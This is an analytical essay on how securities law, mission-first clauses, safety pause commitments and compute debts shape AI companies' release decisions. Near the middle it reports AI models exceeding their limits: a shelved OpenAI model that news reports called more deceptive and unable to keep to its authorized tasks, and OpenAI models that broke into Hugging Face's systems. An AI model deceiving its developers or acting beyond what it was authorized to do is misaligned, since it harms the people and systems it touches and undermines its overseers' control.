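American securities law treats forecasts and plans, which it calls forward-looking statements, more leniently than statements of fact. In 1995, Congress created a "safe harbor" that protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Rosen (2007), in *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, explains that a company can qualify by identifying a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary language". It also qualifies if the statement was too minor to matter, or if the investors suing can't show that the company knew it was false. Any one of these conditions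 is enough, so a company with good warnings might escape liability even for a forecast it knew was wrong.

The safe harbor in the U.S. Code doesn't cover initial public offerings, tender offers, or offerings by partnerships and limited liability companies. These exclusions apply to Anthropic's offering in November 2026 and to most of the ways investors bought into OpenAI before its restructuring.

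Such companies can still use "bespeaks caution", an older defense that judges developed. Private companies can use it too, according to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). They generally must have given sufficient warning and not intended to deceive, although the exact standard varies among federal appeals courts.

The defense does not excuse a false statement about the present. In March 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, later told investors that there had been no material changes to its risk factors. Alphabet had warned in general terms about security failures, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, because a company can mislead them by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

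An AI company would mislead investors if it warned that safety concerns "may" delay its products when its board had already decided to shelve the most profitable one. It would also mislead them if it promised to put safety first after privately deciding never to delay a product.

In an initial public offering, the company is generally liable to buyers for an important false statement in its prospectus, even if the mistake was innocent. Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, finds it unsurprising that companies making these offerings don't share their projections. Buyers may instead get growth forecasts from analysts or the press, without the company's warnings.

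The Securities and Exchange Commission may soon loosen its "gun-jumping" rules, which restrict what companies can say while going public. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). If the rules change, executives could promote their plans more freely while the warnings stayed in the prospectus.

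Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the safe harbor can cover its ordinary forecasts. Its stockholders may therefore have less legal protection against a dishonest forecast next year than they would have had during the offering. They would still have a moral complaint, because a dishonest forecast is still dishonest when it comes with a warning.

### Complaints that survive the warning

The venture investors who considered suing OpenAI in 2023 struggled to explain what they could sue for. They would have had a much stronger case if OpenAI had lied to them when it raised the money. Investors can't meaningfully agree to a term the company has misrepresented, and federal securities law voids terms that make them waive its protections in advance.

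The company must also apply the exception in good faith. If a model is late because the company ran short of chips, managers can't call it a safety delay to avoid blame. Investors agreed to bear the cost of protecting the mission, and the shortage had nothing to do with the mission.

Insiders also cannot use the mission to enrich themselves. The Aestas agreement let the company buy out former members at any time for the fair market value of their interest. Suppose managers announced a long safety delay, bought out former employees while the price was low, and then released the model. The remaining unitholders, including the managers, would gain at the former employees' expense. If the agreement had waived the duty of loyalty, the former employees might have to rely on the implied covenant of good faith.

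Former members would have had trouble finding out about such a scheme. They had no right to inspect the company's books. Once a year, they could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether they had received every payment due to them, but the firm could tell them only yes or no. The release of claims they had to sign to keep their units did preserve some rights, including the right to claim payments that the company had failed to make through gross negligence or willful misconduct.

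A warned investor loses one important complaint, that the company broke its word. Suppose an AI company was honest when it raised money under a mission-first clause, and its directors decide carefully and in good faith that the mission requires a delay. Investors who lose their share of the $4 billion can't fairly make that complaint, because they agreed to bear the loss. The clause resolves this part of the conflict, but only for people who invested.

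## Does putting the mission first put public safety first?

A mission-first clause protects people from being killed by an AI company's models only if the mission requires the company to keep people safe. The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic are broader than public safety.

### A good future and a duty not to endanger

Both companies aim to benefit humanity as a whole. A company with that goal can weigh gains for some people against dangers to others. Anthropic sets such a standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It wants the benefits of its models to outweigh their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large".

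A company owes the duty not to endanger to each person who hasn't accepted the risk, and a benefit to someone else doesn't automatically override it. Suppose a courier taking medicine to a hospital could save a patient by running red lights. The courier may be right that fewer people will die on average, but has no authority to accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians. An ambulance driver may run the same lights because lawmakers, who answer to pedestrians as well as patients, allow it under certain conditions.

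A company devoted to humanity's future has as much reason to prevent a catastrophe caused by a rival as one it would cause itself, but its duty not to endanger the public mainly concerns its own conduct. A company that thinks its rivals are careless may therefore see its mission as a reason to do something dangerous itself.

### The release example with a careless rival

In the invented example, releasing a $4 billion model immediately carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and six months of safety work would cut that to 1 in 10,000. The example can also include a rival whose model would carry a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe if released. The rival has a 10% chance of releasing its model if the company releases immediately and keeps its lead, and a 50% chance if the company waits.

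| Chance of catastrophe, per 1,000 | Release now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| From the company's model | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| From the rival's model | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Waiting makes the company's own model ten times safer but makes the world more dangerous overall. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, releasing the model immediately prevents 1,100 expected deaths compared with waiting. A company that puts its mission first should therefore release the model immediately, and its investors will also get their $4 billion.

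But suppose the rival is careful too, and its model carries only a 1 in 10,000 chance. The total is then about 1.0 per 1,000 if the company releases and 0.15 per 1,000 if it waits, so the same mission requires a delay. With the careless rival, releasing is safer only if waiting would raise the chance of the rival's release by more than 18 percentage points. Nobody can measure that increase precisely, and the company earns $4 billion if it estimates 20 points instead of 15.

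The company could also defend an early release under the duty not to endanger. The people it puts at risk are the same people it protects from the rival, and they are safer overall. If they saw and believed the figures, they might well agree to the release. This is a serious defense, but nobody has asked them, and they would have good reason to want someone other than the company to check the figures.

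The rival can reason the same way. Suppose the two companies are equally careful but each thinks the other is reckless. Both release immediately, and the total risk is about 2 in 1,000. If both had waited, it would have been about 0.2 in 1,000. This kind of trap, in which each side does what seems best given the other's likely choice and both end up worse off, is called a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term in its title.

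### The argument for staying at the frontier

The companies' case for building the most advanced models predates all of their investor agreements. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Not For Private Gain).

The OpenAI Charter commits the company to staying on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic argues in its scaling policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

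Amodei gave his own version in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone else by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He says he has repeatedly found that this pressure is "hugely more effective" if the company applying it is "at the frontier".

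The argument holds if the world is safer with Anthropic or OpenAI at the frontier than without them, even if the companies themselves are not safe. A careful company there can take customers and researchers from careless ones. It can also study dangers that appear only in the strongest models and tell governments about them with some authority. If it leaves, it no longer endangers people itself, but they may be no safer.

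Some evidence supports the race to the top. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy in September 2023. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now require developers to publish such frameworks.

However, Anthropic had this influence when it was worth about $4 billion, compared with OpenAI's $29 billion valuation that April. It needed to be near the frontier but evidently didn't need to lead. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better.

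The argument also gets weaker as a company moves ahead. In the invented example, the rival's carelessness stays the same whatever the company does. In practice, rivals may cut corners to catch up, in which case the leader is partly causing the recklessness it cites as its reason for hurrying. By June 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI to become the most valuable AI laboratory, according to Fortune (2026).

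### What the mission texts require

Anthropic and OpenAI have each stated their aims in several documents, and the wording has changed.

| Document | Stated aim | Where safety comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tax form for 2022 | AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Part of the aim |
| OpenAI's tax form for 2024 | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | Absent from the aim |
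| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity | A separate principle |
| Anthropic's charter (2021) | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" | In the word "responsibly" |
| Anthropic's charter (later versions) | The same, for humanity's long-term benefit | In the word "responsibly" |

Ebrahim, the nonprofit scholar at Tufts, was the first to notice that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission on its tax form, as Fortune (2026) reported. He took the change as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. He also thinks it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it.

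The change is weaker evidence about OpenAI's intentions than it first appears. The new sentence is almost word for word one that had been in the OpenAI Charter since 2018. The same form, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which Altman signed in November 2025, still refers to building AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a passage on the Safety and Security Committee.

Ebrahim's argument about accountability is stronger. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so the mission's wording affects what they may weigh. If the mission called for AI that "safely benefits humanity," a director would find it harder to argue that the benefits of an early release outweigh its dangers. The attorneys general partly made up for the loss of "safely" by requiring the company to follow the OpenAI Charter's principles, which include long-term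 safety.

OpenAI deleted the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" at the same time. The phrase had described OpenAI fairly well when it was a research charity, but it no longer fitted a business that had just removed the cap on its investors' profits.

Of these texts, only the OpenAI Charter commits a company to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. If the rival in the release example were safety-conscious, this commitment could require much more of OpenAI than a six-month delay.

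OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy to keep the promise, and companies seldom say that about their competitors. The promise also doesn't apply if the rival is careless. The Charter's commitment to technical leadership is more relevant then, and it favors speed.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April without repeating the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further, and he wants it to err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. A commitment to work with others can achieve more than a commitment to step aside, since it could slow several companies at once. But it requires their agreement, while OpenAI could have kept the older promise by itself.

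Anthropic's purpose has changed less. Willison (2026), a software developer who collected the company's filings, found only one change of wording after 2021. The word "responsible" gives a director good grounds for delaying a dangerous model by, say, six months. But it describes how Anthropic should develop advanced AI, and because developing it is the purpose, a decision to stop would be harder to defend.

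### Choices that cost money

A costly choice doesn't show that a company's governing document had any influence unless the company would have chosen differently without the document. This is hard to establish because caution can also be good for business.

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice when it refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its models. It lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and told a federal court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on who could make Anthropic stop. Nolan reports that a district court sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated the First Amendment. After losing on appeal, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, so it was still facing the consequences of its refusal when it sold shares to the public.

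Anthropic was willing to lose money over a principle, but the directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the same refusal by arguing that customers value a supplier that keeps to its own rules. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, though its revenue was also growing very fast, so the rise doesn't show that the refusal paid for itself. There is also no public sign that the Trust or a charter clause decided the matter. The refusal limited what one customer could do with Anthropic's models but didn't stop Anthropic from building new ones.

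Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 was closer to the invented example. The company gave access to the model, then its most capable, only to vetted organizations, about 200 in more than 15 countries by June. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the founders say they waited until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

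Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, sees a business reason for this caution. Anthropic's biggest customers are companies such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which pay for trust and predictability. He contrasts Anthropic with xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, which relies heavily on advertising and so gains from a less restrained chatbot that holds people's attention. If he is right, two companies with identical charters might treat safety very differently because they sell to different customers.

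The founders were also telling this story to people they hoped would buy shares, though a company has strong legal reasons not to put an important falsehood in its prospectus. The story is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will delay a release and accept a loss, but it does little to show that anyone could have forced them to if they had wanted to go ahead.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, according to Reuters. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

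The case is consistent with OpenAI Group's rule against considering profit in safety decisions. But a company with no such rule could have made the same decision, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that the delay cost it much less than losing a market would have. The case would be better evidence about the rule if OpenAI published the reasons for the decision and said whether the Safety and Security Committee took part.

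Altman described a different kind of stop after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. He said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals to pause too. But it was responding to an accident that had already happened, and even an investor who cared only about profit would want it to fix a security failure of that size.

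*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers an explanation for the pattern. Customers may reward a company they see refuse a contract or hold back a finished model, but they can't see it decide against training one. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's value kept climbing. Investors may have disagreed with the grades, but the paper's explanation is plausible. It implies that a mission-first clause matters most in decisions about training, where caution earns a company the least.

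### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a written commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind a model's capabilities. The 2023 version of its scaling policy said that tying safeguards to capabilities "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. Anthropic also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

Anthropic removed the pause commitment on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND had judged the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible". One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are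 blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, were more sympathetic. They thought the coordination problem was real and preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any of its existing safeguards.

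Both views can be right, since Anthropic was more honest after the change but the public had less protection. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do comes close to the duty not to endanger, because it depends only on how dangerous the company's own models are. Anthropic replaced that promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such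 models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise covers the release example, where a rival with weak safety measures is close behind the company. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. It promises to delay only where delay is least likely to hand the market to a worse developer. That limit makes sense given its mission, but it means that people at risk from Anthropic's own model have no promise of delay when the race is most dangerous.

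The revision also shows how little Anthropic's governing documents restrict such a change. The scaling policy is separate from the charter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The charter calls for responsible development, but this did not prevent the change because Anthropic could argue that pausing unilaterally would be irresponsible.

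The case is a weaker test of the Trust because directors chosen by the Trust first formed a majority of the board on April 14, seven weeks after the change. Two weeks later, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trustees can now find out more about the risks, but Anthropic has not restored its promise to pause.

### Slowing down together

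In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown in AI development would "likely be a good thing", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In the same post, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". The following month Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

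Some people doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the June post was "a genuine call to slow down". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to win regulations that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic denies this.

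A company risks little by supporting a pause that may never happen, so the statements alone can't settle the question. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also race while asking someone to stop everyone. Better evidence would be money and staff spent on ways to verify a pause, which Anthropic has said it will work on.

Competition law also complicates a pause. According to Lawfare, a laboratory that pauses by itself raises little antitrust concern because the relevant law covers agreements between competitors. An agreed pause carries more risk, depending on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Anthropic considers pausing alone dangerous, even though it is the safest kind of pause under antitrust law.

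### The people who never agreed

People at risk from an AI model are not parties to the company's governing documents and can't sue a PBC's directors for balancing interests badly. They still have the same rights against an AI company as against any other business, and Ebrahim mentions suits accusing OpenAI of wrongful death and negligence. But those suits come after the harm, which is too late if a catastrophe kills the people who would have sued.

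A company can't ask everyone on Earth for permission, and letting any one person veto any risk would stop nearly all useful activity. Societies usually decide which risks to allow through laws and public officials, as they do with ambulances. Altman agrees in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to AI laboratories alone. Until that happens, the companies are deciding how much risk to impose on everyone else.

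Governments can abruptly stop a model after its release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The intervention was a poor substitute for public consent, because the government kept its evidence secret and was already in a legal fight with the company.

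The public also gets less information than investors do. About 30% of Anthropic's prospectus covers risks. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents appear there only as risks to Anthropic. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks, many of which have already hurt people who neither consented nor profited. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

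Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so his complaint is partly about securities law. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its scaling policy, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their catastrophic risks. Outsiders can check these reports, but the policy leaves out many of the everyday harms Chakravorti lists, and the company still makes the judgment itself.

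Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Within three weeks, on November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices.

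The nonprofits don't need to be stockholders or to show that anyone breached a charter. But California requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and someone who only fears a catastrophe has lost neither. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it has spent its own resources countering a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may meet the requirement where such a person could not.

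They would still have to persuade a judge to halt a major industry over a danger that experts dispute. The companies' frontier argument would be weaker against them than against a critic of one laboratory. A court order could stop all five companies at once, without an agreement among them that antitrust law could forbid. None of the five could complain of losing its lead to another, though all could point to the Chinese laboratories that the order wouldn't reach.

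## Where does the pressure go once investors come second?

A company that puts its mission ahead of its investors still has to pay its lenders and suppliers. OpenAI's lenders and cloud providers, for example, were not parties to its old mission-first clause. A supplier that has reserved chips for an AI company can demand payment even if the company missed its sales target for good moral reasons.

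The best argument that mission-first clauses relocate the dilemma concerns debt. Directors who delay a dangerous model no longer wrong their stockholders, but the delay may leave the company unable to repay its lenders. A promise to repay a loan binds the company as firmly as a promise to seek returns did, and it rarely includes an exception for the mission. Breaking it is also more dangerous, because unpaid creditors can force the company into bankruptcy. Creditors rank ahead of stockholders there, and a court could approve a sale of the company's models to a buyer with no public mission.

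Customers and employees need no legal claim to put pressure on a company, because most of them can simply leave.

### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic's November 2 amendment to its prospectus put its future commitments to buy and lease computing power at about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

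From July to September 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought on short contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

Anthropic's net loss looks far more alarming than its operating loss. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

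Mowshowitz considers the notes "already de facto converted". Lenders who take shares become stockholders, so directors can weigh their interests against the mission. But a lender who can choose will convert only if the shares are worth more than the debt. If the company's value has collapsed, the lender will want the money back when the company is least able to repay it.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that on September 30 Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Anthropic then received $91.6 billion from its public offering, including extra shares that the underwriters bought, and $26.0 billion from the private sale to business partners (Anthropic, 2026). Before fees and any spending since September, its cash and investments come to about $250 billion.

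That will not cover the later commitments unless the business keeps growing. The payments due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue is about $68 billion annualized. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

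### What Anthropic could cancel

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power. Its contract with SpaceX gives it more freedom, under the terms disclosed in May 2026 that inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* describes.

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | Main terms on leaving or spending less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
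| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

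None of the exits Sean describes in the three cloud contracts depends on safety. If Anthropic decided that its next model was too dangerous to finish, it would still owe Google the same amount.

Across all its suppliers, agreements worth $213.8 billion include termination rights that can be exercised or conditions that nobody has yet met, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Many of these conditions concern the suppliers, who may still need financing, sites or permits. Such agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that the November 2 filing showed falling due within a year. Anthropic therefore couldn't save much in the first year of a pause by canceling contracts. (It also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, which the total leaves out.)

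The SpaceX contract is different because Anthropic can leave for any reason, including safety. Three months' notice would cost it $3.75 billion. But SpaceX, which builds rival AI models, can leave just as easily.

Anthropic said that computing power on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than on multi-year ones. It plans to replace the short contracts with cheaper long-term capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This should please stockholders, but the lost flexibility will make a pause harder to afford.

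### How a delay affects the money

When a company delays a release, its computing bill stays the same but its revenue suffers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that many customers can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. Some would leave during a delay if a rival released something better, though others would stay because the older models would still work. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, a small fraction of what it has promised its suppliers.

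Pausing the training of new models would cause a different problem. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, compared with about $2.4 billion to run existing ones for customers. During a pause, it would still be paying for the chips it had been using for training. It could use some of them for safety research or to serve more customers, but executives would be strongly tempted to restart early because the company would be spending billions of dollars on equipment that could be training the next model.

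Anthropic may face such a choice soon. It told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its scaling policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Rijo explains that meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

### An invented company with $20 billion

Suppose an AI company has $20 billion in the bank, all from investors who accepted a disclaimer. It owes $30 billion a year for computing under contracts it can't cancel, and earns $25 billion a year. These figures are invented and leave out all other costs. The company spends $5 billion a year more than it earns, so the $20 billion will last four years.

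The directors then delay a new model by six months to make it safer. A rival releases a better one in the meantime, and the company's revenue falls by 40%, to an annual rate of $15 billion.

| | Release on time | Delay, and customers return | Delay, and customers stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill for the six months | $15 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Revenue for the six months | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
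| Gap for the six months | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Cash left afterward | $17.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Yearly gap from then on | $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Total time until the cash runs out | 4 years | 3 years | 16 months |

The delay triples the gap for those six months. The company doesn't have to repay its original investors. But if the customers stay away, it will need new money within 16 months from people who haven't accepted a disclaimer.

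Suppose an AI company asks for $15 billion, enough to operate for one more year. A lender could demand 10% interest, a claim on the company's models if it fails to pay, and immediate repayment if revenue falls below a set level. A cloud provider might postpone its bills in return for exclusive rights to sell the next model. New stockholders could insist on weaker protection for the mission, as OpenAI's later investors did. Any of these funders could also ask for a fixed release date.

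The interest alone would add $1.5 billion a year to the gap. The revenue condition would be more dangerous, because a second safety delay could push revenue below the required level and let the lender demand full repayment. The first delay would therefore leave the directors less free to put the mission first again.

Investors and suppliers already attach conditions to their money. According to inter.capital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more as the company reached certain milestones. If any milestones depended on sales or a new model, a delay could cost Anthropic investment as well as revenue.

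Some lenders also depend on AI companies without lending to them directly. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A separate company would use the money to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. At the time, Augment found no public confirmation that the deal had closed. If it went ahead on those terms, the lenders would rely on Anthropic's lease payments, and no disclaimer to Anthropic's stockholders would affect what the lenders were owed.

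### Paying people in shares

Anthropic's public stockholders can't outvote its founders, but they can sell. A lower share price takes no cash from the company, but it makes hiring and raising money more expensive. At the offer price of $83, a stock grant worth $1 million takes about 12,000 shares. If the price halves, the company has to offer about 24,000 shares or pay more in cash. Its existing employees also lose half the value of their stock, which makes them easier for a rival to recruit.

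Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in stock when the company went public (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of almost $44 million each. At least 400 early employees were set to have $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). An employee with the average stake who argues for a delay that lowers the share price by 10% is arguing for a personal loss of more than $4 million. The theory of amoral drift predicts this pressure from employees who own stock.

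Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money ahead of the mission. Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The question is sensible, but most candidates can guess which answer the company wants.

Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who can sell $44 million in stock doesn't need next year's salary and can afford to resign over safety. Palazzolo was already asking whether employees would leave on the day trading began, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* The effect on safety depends on who leaves. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. If the employees closest to that movement leave first, fewer of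 those who remain may be willing to support an expensive delay.

### Why Anthropic could afford to wait

Anthropic could lose the $4 billion at stake in the release example and still have more than 98% of its cash and investments. Even if it earned nothing for a year, it could pay that year's computing commitments about three and a half times over, though it would also have to pay salaries and other costs.

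It can do this largely because it raised so much of its money by selling stock, and it never has to repay that money. If it had borrowed the same $250 billion, it would have far less freedom to wait. It can use funds from investors who have accepted that the mission may cost them financially to pay suppliers who haven't accepted that risk.

Anthropic also tries to avoid promising more than it can pay. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing power years before it knows how much revenue it will have. It therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. This leaves room for a delay in most cases, but a long pause could itself cause a worse result than the one Anthropic planned for.

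Founder control also limits investor pressure, because investors can't replace the founders' directors after one bad quarter. The largest business partners have no votes, although their shares generally gain votes if sold to an outsider, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

The partners still have power as suppliers, and their stakes give them mixed motives. At the offer price, Google's 13.4% of Anthropic is worth about $190 billion and Amazon's 14.6% about $200 billion. Each stake is worth more than the minimum Anthropic owes its holder for computing, so either company would probably rather postpone a bill than let Anthropic fail. Both would also prefer a profitable release to a delay that lowered the value of their shares. Lenders who financed the chips may own no Anthropic stock, which would give them less reason to be patient.

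Public disclosure can also reduce the pressure. Anyone lending to Anthropic now can read about its public benefit, its commitments and its warnings that safety may slow it down, and set the interest rate accordingly. But a listed company reports its results every quarter, so investors and rival recruiters would soon see what a delay had cost.

Investors might not react very strongly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue didn't keep up, MarketWatch reported. That loss of about 11% would be significant but wouldn't threaten the company's survival.

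The relocation argument is therefore fairly weak for a single delayed release at Anthropic today. It is much stronger for a pause of several years, because the company's payments after 2027 far exceed what its current revenue could cover. It is also stronger for companies with less cash, such as the invented company.

### Extending the priority to suppliers and lenders

Sharma argues that a company should "fund the pause" before it needs one. Before the board approves a launch, the finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and pay. Ninety days' worth of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year is about $17 billion, which it could easily cover. Sharma also wants boards to record, before a release goes ahead, who overrode the pause and why, so that a chief executive can't wait until after the release to explain the decision.

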